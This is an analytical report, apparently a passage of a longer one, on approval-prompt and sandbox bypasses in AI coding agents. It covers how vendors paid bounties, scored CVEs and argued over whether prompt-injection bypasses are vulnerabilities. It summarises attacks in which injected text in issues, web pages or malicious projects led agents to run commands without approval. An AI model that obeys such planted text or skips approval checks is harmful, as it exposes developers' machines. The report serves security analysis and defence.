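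Google's reason for paying less is fair, because an attack that needs the user to trust a malicious project will succeed less often than one that starts when a stranger files an issue. But the same team reported a very similar flaw to Cursor. In both the Cursor flaw and the Antigravity flaw in project task settings, the agent changed settings that another part of the editor later acted on. Cursor's flaw received a CVE with a high score of 8.5, whereas Google marked its own flaw down.

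The two decisions do not directly contradict each other, because a CVSS score measures technical severity, while Google was deciding how to treat a bounty report. Antigravity's users still had reason to expect protection. Pillar's title for the second Antigravity finding describes it as a bypass of Secure Mode, and Google had paid Lisichkin in March for another bypass of that mode.

Cohen and colleagues would also dispute that the attack is difficult. They argue that coding agents routinely read documentation, issues and web pages that outsiders wrote, so hostile text will reach the model in ordinary use. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of activity, so it benefits if the danger looks large. Still, Anthropic and Cursor have published high scores for flaws that depend on injected text, which suggests that Pillar's view is not unusual.

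The Codex flaw is the clearest approval bypass of the seven, because Codex trusted a command by its name without fully checking what the command would do. OpenAI rated the flaw high and paid a bounty, the only payment Pillar reports for any of the seven. Both decisions fit OpenAI's practice of treating the approval prompt as a security control even though Codex also has a sandbox.

Cursor fixed at least two of the findings in version 3.0.0, released on 2 April. Pillar was still waiting for a CVE on one of them 109 days later. Pillar mentions no reward from Cursor for any finding.

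### The three agents at Black Hat

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat conference. An attacker could start each attack with a single GitHub issue. Meged tested the agents in the vendors' own projects with default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that this meant no vendor could blame a customer's configuration.

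Google had already disclosed the Google flaw in its April advisory on Gemini CLI. That advisory is the only reference in MITRE's record for CVE-2026-12537, which is scored 10.0, and Rankiteo's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* links Meged's finding to the same advisory. Anyone counting critical flaws in coding agents from press reports could easily count this one three times, in April, June and August.

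Accounts of the talk also suggest that the CVE record is incomplete. Rankiteo describes an attack that exploited restrictions Gemini CLI did not enforce, which sounds like the ignored allowlist in the April advisory. The CVE record credits Meged but omits that fault, so it now seems less likely that Lisichkin alone reported the fault. Meged may have reported both faults, with Google describing only one in the record.

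Google's April redesign of Gemini CLI's trust checks was the largest change by any of the three vendors. Anthropic instead released several rounds of patches. According to Witts, Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub workflow, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one, even though Claude Code already ran commands through 23 checks. This supports Guan's April criticism of Anthropic. He had warned about a different tool, but in both cases Anthropic first closed the reported route and left the agent with broad access. Anthropic eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316.

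Anthropic paid a bounty for each of Meged's reports, Rankiteo says, but the amounts are not public. Meged objected that paying for one bypass at a time can hide the design problem behind all of them. That worry is reasonable, since a vendor could treat three related flaws as separate small repairs. But the payments also gave Meged a reason to test each patch, and his tests showed that the first two were insufficient. He would have had less reason to continue if Anthropic had closed his second and third reports as duplicates of a planned general fix, as its May policy allows for some approval bypasses.

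The Codex case involved a different kind of flaw. OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder, and the second run, which had more access, trusted an instruction file that an attacker could have changed during the first. OpenAI separated the two runs and documented the file as untrusted input, according to eSecurity Planet, which lists no CVE for the flaw.

OpenAI's position that its sandbox had worked as designed is consistent with that description, because the failure was in what one run passed to the next. It also helps explain why there was no CVE, since OpenAI had fixed a workflow in its own project and users had no product version to replace. But eSecurity Planet reports that other organisations with similar two-stage workflows may still be exposed. OpenAI's fix did not protect them, and they are more likely to miss a note in the documentation than an advisory.

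Google had to repair software that its customers had installed, whereas OpenAI could repair its own workflow. Google's score of 10.0 and OpenAI's lack of a score therefore don't show that OpenAI is more reluctant to admit flaws. Anthropic and Google are a better comparison, because both changed their products and both ended up with a CVE.

### Two wider tests

Wiz reported one flaw, GhostApproval, to six vendors. The flaw let a malicious project trick an agent into acting outside its workspace without the user noticing. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high and fixed it. Claude Code and Windsurf were also affected, but ITPro does not name their makers among the vendors that did this.

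Google rated GhostApproval critical or high even though the flaw, like those in Pillar's reports, required a malicious project. Google may have treated Pillar's reports differently because the flaws differed in how much the user had to do, or because different people at Google assessed them.

The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in seven agents that let the version-control settings in a received project run commands. Four of the eight still had no patch when the article appeared in September. The flaws are so similar that the type of attack alone is unlikely to explain why some were patched and others weren't, although some products can be much harder to repair than others.

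### The known payments

Vendors seldom publish individual rewards, and researchers often mention a payment without giving the amount. The table includes the payments known from the cases above and from the vendors' separate records.

| Vendor | Report | Payment | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Guan, Claude Code Security Review | $100 | No reward table; the May 2026 rules mention only $100 |
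| Anthropic | Meged, Claude Code's GitHub workflow | A bounty for each report, amounts undisclosed | As above |
| Anthropic | CodeAnt AI, control of Mac applications | Undisclosed | As above |
| Google | Guan, Gemini CLI on GitHub | $1,337 | Highest base reward of $10,000 to $20,000 in the AI programme, depending on the product |
| Google | xplo1t-sec, Gemini CLI custom commands | Undisclosed | As above, if the AI programme applied |
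| Google | Lisichkin, Antigravity file search | Undisclosed | As above |
| GitHub | Guan, Copilot coding agent | $500 | At least $20,000 for a critical flaw at the time; $250 to $10,000 in the public programme since July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Pillar, Codex CLI allowlist | Undisclosed, for a high-severity flaw | $200 at first for minor findings; now up to $100,000 for exceptional ones |

No payment is known for an approval bypass in Cursor, in Microsoft's part of Copilot or in the AWS agents.

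The three known payments total $1,937, all for Guan's research, and each is near the bottom of the vendor's advertised range. Google's $1,337 is about 13 per cent of the highest base reward in the lowest tier of its AI programme. GitHub's public rewards before July were at least double what they are now, so even a low-severity flaw should have earned $500 or more in April. Guan therefore received no more than GitHub's usual minimum for reporting an attack that defeated three of its protections.

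The sums are also small compared with the wider bounty market. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, or roughly $35,600 each. That average covers many products, and some researchers probably sent in several reports, so it does not show what Microsoft would pay for one flaw in Copilot.

Three amounts from one researcher are a poor guide to what vendors usually pay for an approval bypass. A researcher who feels underpaid has more reason to publish the amount, and the undisclosed rewards may have been much larger. OpenAI's payment to Pillar would be the most useful to know, because it is the clearest case here of a vendor rating an ordinary approval bypass as high severity and paying for it.

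## Why severity scores for similar bypasses differ

Vendors publish far more severity scores than bounty amounts, and anyone can recalculate a score from the judgements behind it. The Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773 scored 7.8 and the Codex flaw CVE-2025-61260 scored 9.8, although both could let a malicious project run an attacker's commands on a developer's computer. The whole gap comes from two judgements about whether the attacker works over a network and whether the victim has to do anything.

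### The formula

FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, has a scorer make eight judgements under version 3.1. Four concern how easy the attack is, and three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, is whether the damage crosses a security boundary. Each judgement has a fixed numerical value. If the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
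- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

An attacker who can run any command can read, change and delete the user's files, so scorers often rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, which gives each a value of 0.56. The impact score is then 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.873.

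The scores in the table are for attacks that have low complexity (a weight of 0.77) and don't require the attacker to have an account (0.85). A local attack has a weight of 0.55 and a network attack 0.85. The weight for user interaction is 0.62 if the attack requires it and 0.85 if it doesn't.

| Attack vector | User interaction | Exploitability | Impact + exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
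| Local | Required | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 |
| Local | None | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.515 | 8.388 | 8.4 |
| Network | Required | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
| Network | None | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 |

FIRST rates scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and scores of 9.0 or above as critical, so only the last row is critical. When FIRST fitted the formula, it accepted results up to 0.5 points outside the intended band. The 0.4-point difference between 8.4 and 8.8 is smaller than that margin and therefore means little, but the 2-point difference between 7.8 and 9.8 is four times the margin.

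Readers can't tell from a score alone which judgements produced it. For example, one of OpenAI's Codex flaws is rated 7.3. A local attack that needs both an account and user interaction and does full damage would get that score, as would a network attack that needs neither and does slight damage. FIRST therefore requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the list of judgements too.

### Two judgements, two points

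Microsoft scored CVE-2025-53773 as a local attack that requires user interaction (first row of the table). CISA scored CVE-2025-61260, the Codex flaw that Mill and Vanunu described, as a network attack that requires no user interaction (last row). Their other six judgements were identical. If CISA had also scored the Codex flaw as a local attack that requires user interaction, its score would have been 7.8.

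The Claude Code flaw CVE-2025-54795 has two severity scores. According to GCVE, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1, assuming no user interaction. GitHub scored it 8.7 under version 4.0, assuming "passive" interaction.

The different versions explain only part of this gap. If the NVD had counted user interaction, its score would have been 8.8, or 0.1 above GitHub's. If GitHub had assumed no interaction, its score would have been 9.3, according to a worked example from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The judgement about interaction therefore accounts for between 0.6 and 1.0 of the 1.1 points, depending on the version used.

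### The two scores for CVE-2026-26268

MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) lists GitHub's severity score of 8.1 for CVE-2026-26268, while Intruder lists a 9.9 for the same flaw. The 9.9 is probably the NVD's, because Intruder marks it "Primary", as the NVD does with its own score for the Claude Code flaw.

Both scorers assumed a network attack, no user interaction, full damage and a changed scope. They disagreed about attack complexity and required privileges, which GitHub rated high and the other scorer rated low.

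If the scope is changed, the scorer uses a different formula. Impact is 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵, which equals 6.048. The scorer then multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08.

- GitHub's judgements: exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.50 × 0.85 = 1.307, and 1.08 × (6.048 + 1.307) = 7.943, which rounds up to 8.0.
- The other scorer's judgements: exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.110, and 1.08 × (6.048 + 3.110) = 9.890, which rounds up to 9.9.

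The 9.9 is correct given the judgements behind it, but GitHub's 8.1 should be 8.0, the score in Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026). GitHub's calculator has made this kind of error before, giving another flaw with a changed scope 9.7 instead of 9.6, as srmish-jfrog reported in *Miscalculation of CVSS 3.1 score vs. NVD/FIRST CVSS calculator*. The calculator probably used the impact formula that FIRST intends for environmental scores, which customers calculate for their own systems, because that formula produces both wrong scores.

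The remaining 1.9 points reflect a real disagreement between the scorers. Lowering the complexity alone raises the score from 8.0 to 9.1, and lowering the privileges as well raises it to 9.9. Neither scorer's reasons are public, but NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/06/2026* (2026) includes the NVD's reasons for making the same kind of change to another flaw's score. The NVD lowered the complexity because its analyst found no sign that the attack required a race condition, a secret or intercepted traffic. It set the privileges to low because the description mentioned an attacker with a user's access but not high privileges.

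For an AI agent, the privileges an attack requires depend on who counts as the attacker. In the CVE description, the attacker is a malicious agent, which already has some of the user's access rights. If the attacker is instead the person who wrote the injected text, who may have no access, the score is 10.0.

GitHub and the NVD also often disagree about ordinary software. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 07/15/2026* (2026), GitHub's judgements matched the NVD's in 267 of 320 cases across 40 CVEs, an average of 1.3 differences per CVE. Two differences on one Cursor flaw are therefore not unusual.

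Scores also depend on whether a bypass changes the scope. FIRST's user guide for CVSS 3.1 (2019) counts a sandbox escape as a change of scope if it causes harm outside the sandbox. But Cato's two Cursor sandbox escapes are scored 9.8 under version 3.1, which implies an unchanged scope, since a changed scope would have given 10.0 with the same assumptions about the attack. FIRST sees no change of scope where a valid path across the boundary already exists. This applies to a failed approval prompt, because the agent can already reach the rest of the computer when the user approves a command.

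### Whether text in a project is a network attack

FIRST's guide supports rating most attacks through malicious projects as "local". An attack is local if a person has to download harmful content that could equally have arrived on a USB stick, however the content was distributed. In the guide's example, a browser saves a malicious document and a separate office program opens it. The case is much the same when a developer copies a project with one tool and opens it with a coding agent.

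However, an attack counts as a network attack if the flawed program itself receives the harmful data, as a browser does. A coding agent that fetches a web page or reads an issue on GitHub fits that description. The same fault in a command check could therefore be scored as local if the injected text arrives in a copied project, or as network if the agent finds it online. FIRST asks scorers to assume the reasonable worst case, so "network" is a defensible rating for the Claude Code flaw.

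A network rating is harder to defend for the Codex flaw, because Codex read harmful settings from a project already on the computer. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector*, a reference page from a US vulnerability coordination centre, counts tricking a user into opening a malicious document as a local attack. Starting an agent in a malicious project is very similar.

Security companies disputed this scoring before coding agents existed. Tripwire complained that FIRST's guide called attacks through malicious files local, while one of its examples scored a malicious PDF as a network attack. Flashpoint objected that the local label doesn't account for files that a link can open automatically. This objection has some merit, since an attacker on another continent can publish a malicious project and wait for someone to open it. But FIRST uses the attack vector to describe how the vulnerable program receives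 the data, not where the attacker is.

The NVD's scoring practice may also push scores upwards. In an older case, the NVD chose "network" as the attack vector because it lacked information. A short advisory that doesn't explain how the text reaches the agent could therefore get a higher score than a detailed one.

### Whether asking the agent a question counts

In CVSS version 3.1, a flaw requires user interaction if a separate user "or user-initiated process" has to take part. An agent that starts work when a developer types a request fits that description, so on a plain reading user interaction is "required". The NVD also counts opening files and clicking links as user interaction, according to its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 03/11/2026* (2026).

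The NVD nevertheless scored the Claude Code flaw as requiring no user interaction. The flaw's description mentions the untrusted content but not the developer who asks Claude Code to work on it. In another case, the NVD chose "none" because it had not identified any interaction, and it may have done the same here. That doesn't explain its score for the Codex flaw, because that flaw's description says the attack starts when a user runs Codex.

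A better argument for rating user interaction as "none" is that people use a coding agent by giving it requests, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade the victim to do anything unusual. CVSS 3.1 can't express this, because it treats making an ordinary request the same as clicking through three warnings.

Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) separates passive from active user interaction. Passive interaction is limited and involuntary, such as running a program that calls a malicious file planted on the computer. Active interaction includes accepting a prompt or dismissing a security warning. An ordinary approval bypass is therefore passive. A misleading approval prompt would be active, and score lower, because the user has to accept it.

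That distinction casts doubt on AWS's "passive" rating for the Amazon Q flaw that Wiz reported. AWS maintains that the user had to accept a trust prompt, which would make the correct rating "active" under FIRST's definition. The "passive" rating better fits Wiz's account, in which no prompt appeared.

### Where the model's unreliability would enter

A model may follow injected text in one attempt and ignore it in the next. In CVSS 3.1, this would affect the attack complexity rating. FIRST uses "low" for attacks in which the attacker can expect "repeatable success" and "high" for those that depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control. Choosing "high" instead of "low" would reduce a score of 9.8 to 8.1, 8.8 to 7.5, and 7.8 to 7.0. GitHub may have chosen "high" for CVE-2026-26268 because the model doesn't follow injected text reliably.

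In CVSS 4.0, attack complexity covers only protections that the attacker has to defeat. A separate metric, attack requirements, covers attacks that may need several attempts because of conditions the attacker doesn't fully control. A model that follows the attacker's instructions one time in five seems to fit under attack requirements. If the model refuses the other times because of safety training, a scorer could instead count that training as a protection and raise the attack complexity. GitHub did neither when it scored the Claude Code flaw.

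Scorers have good reasons to leave the model's behavior out of the score. A base score should describe properties that stay constant over time, and an attack's success rate can change with each new model. FIRST also tells scorers to assume that the attacker knows the target's weaknesses well, and such an attacker could test the wording of a prompt in advance. A "low" rating for attack complexity is therefore reasonable for a broken command check, but less so for a finding like Tenable's on Copilot, which depended mainly on the model following the attacker's instructions.

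A permissive setting should not lower the score either. FIRST tells scorers to assume the program has any reasonable settings the attack needs. Settings are unreasonable if they deliberately disable security features or if the vendor says nobody should use them. An auto-approve mode could count as reasonable or unreasonable, depending on how the vendor describes it.

### Microsoft's "Important" label

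Microsoft has used one label, Important, for Copilot flaws with scores from 5.0 to 8.8.

| Flaw | Score | FIRST's band | Microsoft's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62453 | 5.0 | Medium | Important |
| CVE-2026-65675 | 7.1 | High | Important |
| CVE-2025-53773 | 7.8 | High | Important |
| CVE-2026-21518 | 8.8 | High | Important |

Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws does not rely on CVSS scores, so this is not an error. But the label does not help customers rank these four flaws.

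Microsoft describes both CVE-2025-53773 and CVE-2026-21518 as command injection flaws, but scored the 2026 flaw a full point higher. The whole difference comes from the attack vector, which Microsoft rated as local for the 2025 flaw and network for the 2026 one. It made the same judgements about both flaws otherwise. The attacks may have reached Copilot by different routes, but the higher score doesn't mean that the 2026 flaw does more damage.

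### AIVSS and other proposals

OWASP has proposed a separate system for agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 appeared on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP argues that an agent's abilities multiply the harm from an ordinary flaw, so AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it:

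- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include the agent's autonomy, the power of its tools, its memory and the variability of its behaviour. Each is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is normally 0.97 but falls to 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

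One of OWASP's examples, an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session, has a CVSS score of 8.7, the same score GitHub gave the Claude Code flaw. Its factors add up to 8, so the uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 1.009 and the final score is 9.7. With partial protections the same flaw would score 8.1, and with strong ones 6.5. The flaw could be rated critical, high or medium depending on a single judgement about how well the protections work, and vendors and researchers already disagree about that.

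AIVSS would also make the disagreement about user interaction harder to see without resolving it. With the same AIVSS factors, a CVSS score of 8.7 becomes 9.7 and a score of 9.3 becomes 9.8. The gap shrinks only because AIVSS raises both scores towards 10. In OWASP's ten examples, AIVSS raises the number of critical flaws from three to seven and the lowest score from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP chose those examples to illustrate major risks, but a security team that received such a list would have trouble deciding what to fix first.

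Two of the AIVSS factors complicate the scoring of approval bypasses. The autonomy factor is 0 if a person always approves the agent's actions and 1 if the agent acts alone in critical systems. OWASP doesn't make clear whether to score the agent as designed, with its approval prompt, or as it behaves when the prompt fails. The other factor, variable behaviour, raises an AIVSS score, whereas an attack that succeeds only sometimes can score lower in CVSS.

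OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional, advises against averaging scores, and asks users to compare severity bands instead of decimals. It also warns that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable with CVSS scores, although it uses the same bands for both, which encourages readers to compare them.

OWASP is also adapting Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a decision-tree method, to agents. It intends the trees to complement AIVSS by turning scores into decisions about repairs. CISA already records some of the inputs for such a tree. It gave the Claude Code flaw, the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773 and CVE-2026-26268 identical entries: no exploitation, not automatable, total technical impact. These entries are more consistent than the scores, but they all come from one agency, while the scores come from several competing scorers. The entries still involve judgement. CISA called the Codex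 attack automatable but not the Copilot one, although both depend on a developer using an agent in a malicious project.

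## Whether a bypass that needs prompt injection or a permissive setting is a vulnerability

A severity score takes for granted that there is a vulnerability to score. When vendors refuse a report of an approval bypass, that is usually what they dispute. Put together, their replies to researchers amount to this argument:

1. The user chose to open the hostile content.
2. The user trusted the folder, or turned on a mode in which the agent acts without asking.
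3. Prompt injection is a general weakness of language models, not a flaw in one product.
4. The product therefore broke no promise.

Vendors tend to rely on one premise at a time. Cursor used the first against Mindgard and Manifold, and Microsoft used the second against Tenable.

### Opening hostile content

The first premise rests on the fact that, in all programming, a downloaded project can contain scripts that do anything its user can do. Nobody blames the build tool when a developer runs a malicious script. The developer also has a better idea than the vendor of where the project came from. Attackers do distribute malicious projects. Microsoft has described a set of them, some of which ran the attackers' code as soon as a developer opened and trusted them in VS Code.

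But a developer who asks an agent to explain an unfamiliar project is reading its code without running it, and vendors encourage this use. According to the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, Anthropic has proposed that security teams use Claude Code and related tools to scan open-source libraries for vulnerabilities. Someone who scans a library to find out whether it is safe can't be expected to know beforehand.

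The first premise covers how the attacker's text reached the agent but not what the user agreed the agent could do next, so vendors also need the second premise.

### Trusting the folder

*Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Immersive Labs, 2026) quotes Anthropic's fullest statement of the second premise. Immersive Labs had reported that if a maintainer who trusted a project months ago switched to a stranger's proposed change and started Claude Code, the stranger's code could run before the maintainer typed anything. Anthropic answered that the security boundary is the trust decision, which covers the project's configuration and "content subsequently checked out into it, including other branches". It added that VS Code's workspace trust works the same way.

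Microsoft had defended that model early in 2026. On 20 January, Jamf Threat Labs described how attackers were abusing automatic tasks, which are commands that a project can have VS Code run when a developer opens its folder. Daniel Imms, a member of the VS Code team, joined a long Hacker News discussion of the report. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* covered the exchange in February.

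Imms wrote that workspace trust "is literally the protection here", and that VS Code warns people before they give up that protection. The editor and its extensions need to run code from a project to offer features such as completion and testing. Turning off automatic tasks would not protect someone who trusted a malicious project, because the attacker could use another feature. People who are unsure about a project can decline to trust it and work in Restricted Mode, which disables the risky features. Imms keeps known projects in one trusted folder and unfamiliar ones in another, and decides whether to trust each unfamiliar project when opening it.

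Other participants replied that people see the question so often that they click through it. One had used VS Code for years without knowing exactly what Restricted Mode does. Another complained that the warning that VS Code "may automatically execute files" reads like boilerplate. A researcher wanted a specific warning whenever a project contains a tasks file. Imms answered that "may" is accurate because the editor can't know what its extensions will do, and that the team had left out technical detail to keep the decision simple. Imms wrote that at some point "it's really on the user" not to dismiss the warning and approve things they don't trust.

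Imms also conceded that VS Code should probably open temporary and system folders in Restricted Mode without asking, and filed requests for that and for clearer wording. Imms doubted that Microsoft would ever open every project that way, because it would confuse people and change the product too much. Microsoft had tried something similar in early designs of workspace trust, which started in Restricted Mode and delayed the trust question for as long as possible (Microsoft, 2021).

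Soon after the exchange, Microsoft turned automatic tasks off by default, a change Imms had already said was planned. Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) lists the reasons as improving security and preventing "unintended execution". The change doesn't prove that the old default was a vulnerability, but it weakens the claim that trusting a folder has to mean accepting everything in it, because Microsoft was able to exclude automatic tasks by default.

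### What the user is told

Consent also depends on the wording of the prompt that asks users to trust a folder. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compares this prompt in four command-line agents. All four preselect "yes" and start tool servers named in the project once the user trusts the folder.

| Agent | Mentions tool servers | Lists each server |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
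| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

When Claude Code asks whether to trust a folder, the question used to mention the servers and offer to trust the folder with them turned off. Anthropic removed both in version 2.1. It declined Adversa's report because it considers a yes to be consent to the project's whole configuration. Adversa objects that the question doesn't describe what people are consenting to, though it doesn't contest where Anthropic draws the boundary. The objection is hard to answer because the earlier wording did mention the servers. Claude Code also shows a separate red warning, with "no" preselected, when a project would switch on the mode that skips approval prompts.

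The user may have no real alternative to trusting the workspace. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity* calls a trusted workspace "a required prerequisite to use the product", and Immersive Labs makes the same complaint about Claude Code. A developer who wants the agent's help in judging whether a project is safe must first declare it safe. VS Code's Restricted Mode is a better option for people who only want to read the files themselves.

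VentureBeat groups TrustFall with three other 2026 disclosures and concludes that Anthropic consistently treats the trust decision as the security boundary. This consistency lets researchers predict how Anthropic will respond to a report, but it doesn't help users who have never read the company's threat model.

### Turning on a permissive mode

Selecting a mode is a more deliberate choice than answering a trust question, at least when the user has to look for the mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses approval prompts. A vendor can reasonably say that users who chose this mode asked for commands to run without approval.

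That defence is harder to use for auto mode, in which a second model screens the agent's actions. According to the same announcement, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode from 14 August 2026 unless the user or an administrator had set something else, so users who never changed the setting didn't accept its risk by choosing it.

Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that began with a request to summarise a web page. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. Rehberger paraphrased the reply as saying that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". Anthropic closed the report as informative, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, which defends the decision. Crosley argues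 that a classifier can't catch every chain of steps that each look harmless, so people who need a firm limit should isolate the agent from the rest of the computer.

That seems right about a classifier that examined an action and misjudged it, but it wouldn't apply to a coding error that let an action skip the classifier. Anthropic recommends auto mode partly for safety, so its users can fairly expect the check to run, even if they can't count on its result.

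### Prompt injection as a general weakness

A practical argument supports the third premise. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, vendors would keep receiving reports of problems they couldn't fix, and administrators would receive advisories with no safe version to install. Pan adds in *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* that bounty rules assume software with a definite specification. A model that is supposed to "respond helpfully" has no pass-or-fail test like the one for a login check.

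An approval prompt can be tested, because it either appears or it doesn't. Vendors also present these prompts as a defence against prompt injection. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, for example, lists the permission system first among its safeguards against such attacks. Since the prompts are there partly because models are susceptible to injection, a vendor can't use that weakness to excuse a bypass.

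A vendor might answer that newer models rarely follow injected instructions, so approval prompts would rarely be needed to stop them. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even with approval prompts bypassed and no additional safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% of the time with full access.

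These results are a reason to think attacks on the Claude models will seldom work, but they don't show that such attacks are impossible. The testers had tuned their attacks against an older model, whereas a real attacker can tune them against the one the victim uses. Rehberger's attack worked in auto mode. Crosley reports that it worked against one of the three models in the test. A low success rate also makes a flaw less urgent, but it doesn't show that the approval prompt worked.

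Vendors have undermined the third premise by accepting reports with the same precondition. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and AWS have all published CVEs for attacks that start with injected instructions. *From Prompt to Exploit* (Tokarev, November 2025) describes two Gemini CLI flaws that Google fixed through its reward programme. It classes one of them simply as prompt injection.

Researchers sometimes read too much into these precedents. An earlier CVE shows that the vendor didn't think the precondition ruled out a vulnerability, but the researcher still has to show that something in the product failed.

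### A failed control and a granted permission

Whether a product failed to do what its vendor promised depends on whether a documented control failed to work as described, and whether the user had already granted the permission that the agent used. Disputes tend to confuse these two questions. Vendors argue that the user trusted the folder, as if that proved every control had worked, when it only addresses permission. Researchers often start with the fact that the agent ran malware, which describes the harm but doesn't answer either question.

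The April 2026 flaw in Gemini CLI shows why bypasses that need prompt injection and bypasses that need a permissive setting should be judged separately. Users had given the tool broad permission by turning on auto-approve mode, but the allowlist they had set to limit it failed, so Google was right to publish an advisory.

In TrustFall, by contrast, the trust question appeared and the user accepted it, so no control failed. But many users wouldn't have known what they were permitting, which is a defect in the question. A vendor can fix the question without conceding that everything that happens after the user accepts is a vulnerability. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it reworded its trust question and published an advisory.

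A weakness of this test is that vendors write the documentation. In October 2025, Anthropic's *How we approach security* said that Claude Code could write only within the project, "creating a clear security boundary". The current version says that this boundary is a permission prompt, and that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user can. The new text is more accurate, but the protection it describes is weaker. Vendors should judge a report against the documentation users could read at the time.

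The 2025 page also told users that they were responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. Vendors sometimes cite such sentences against researchers, but this one supports the researchers when the agent runs a command without asking for approval, because users can't review a command they were never shown.

### Five situations

The table applies each vendor's published rules to five situations. Where a vendor has no rule, the table uses the reasons the vendor gave for past decisions. In all five situations, the attacker's text is assumed to come from a project or web page. "Yes" means that the rule or reasons imply that the situation is a vulnerability, whether or not the vendor would pay for the report.

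| Vendor | Built-in safe list admits a harmful command | User's allowlist entry covers more than its text suggests | Other software runs a file edited in auto-accept mode | Agent acts before the trust question | Agent acts after the user trusts the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, but perhaps closed as a duplicate | Yes, if the command should have triggered a prompt | Only if the file is protected or outside the folder | Yes | No |
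| Google | Probably | Yes | No clear rule | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Depends on whether the command matches the approval | Only if the file is outside the folder | Yes | No |
| GitHub | Yes | Depends on whether confirmation was required | Probably not | Yes under its bounty page, doubtful under its May post | No |
| Cursor | Outside the bounty | Outside the bounty | Outside the bounty | Outside the bounty | Outside the bounty |
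| OpenAI | Yes | No clear rule | No clear rule | Yes | No clear rule |
| AWS | Yes, though without a CVE in 2025 | No clear rule | Unclear | Yes | Yes, in at least two cases |

Researchers can most easily argue that a bypass is a vulnerability when it involves the built-in list, because the vendor chose the commands, the user granted nothing, and a prompt that should have appeared didn't. Anthropic promises in Claude Code's documentation that commands which match no rule "require approval by default". GitHub refused PromptArmor's report and AWS refused a CVE for Amazon Q in this situation, and both decisions look wrong on this test. Cursor's rule has the oddest result, because it would exclude even a mistake that only Cursor could have made.

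A user's own allowlist entry is harder to judge. If a user allows one command and the agent accepts a different command attached to it, the agent's matching has failed, as it did in the Gemini CLI flaw that Tracebit reported. But a user who allows a program that can run any code has permitted any code, perhaps without realising it. In June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic considers many of those rules equivalent in practice to allowing everything.

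According to VS Code's documentation, people should save an approval only when they "intend to permit matching future calls". That is fair if they can predict what will match. Anthropic doesn't rely entirely on users to do this. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code. In Manual mode, it still prompts for a command it can't fully analyse, even if an allow rule covers part of that command. Anthropic has therefore promised more than literal matching, and researchers can hold the company to that promise.

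A user who turns on an auto-accept mode for edits has granted the permission that the agent uses. Under Anthropic's exclusion, that user is responsible if other software later runs the edited file. This is defensible for ordinary project files, because a developer who lets an agent edit a test file can expect the test program to run it.

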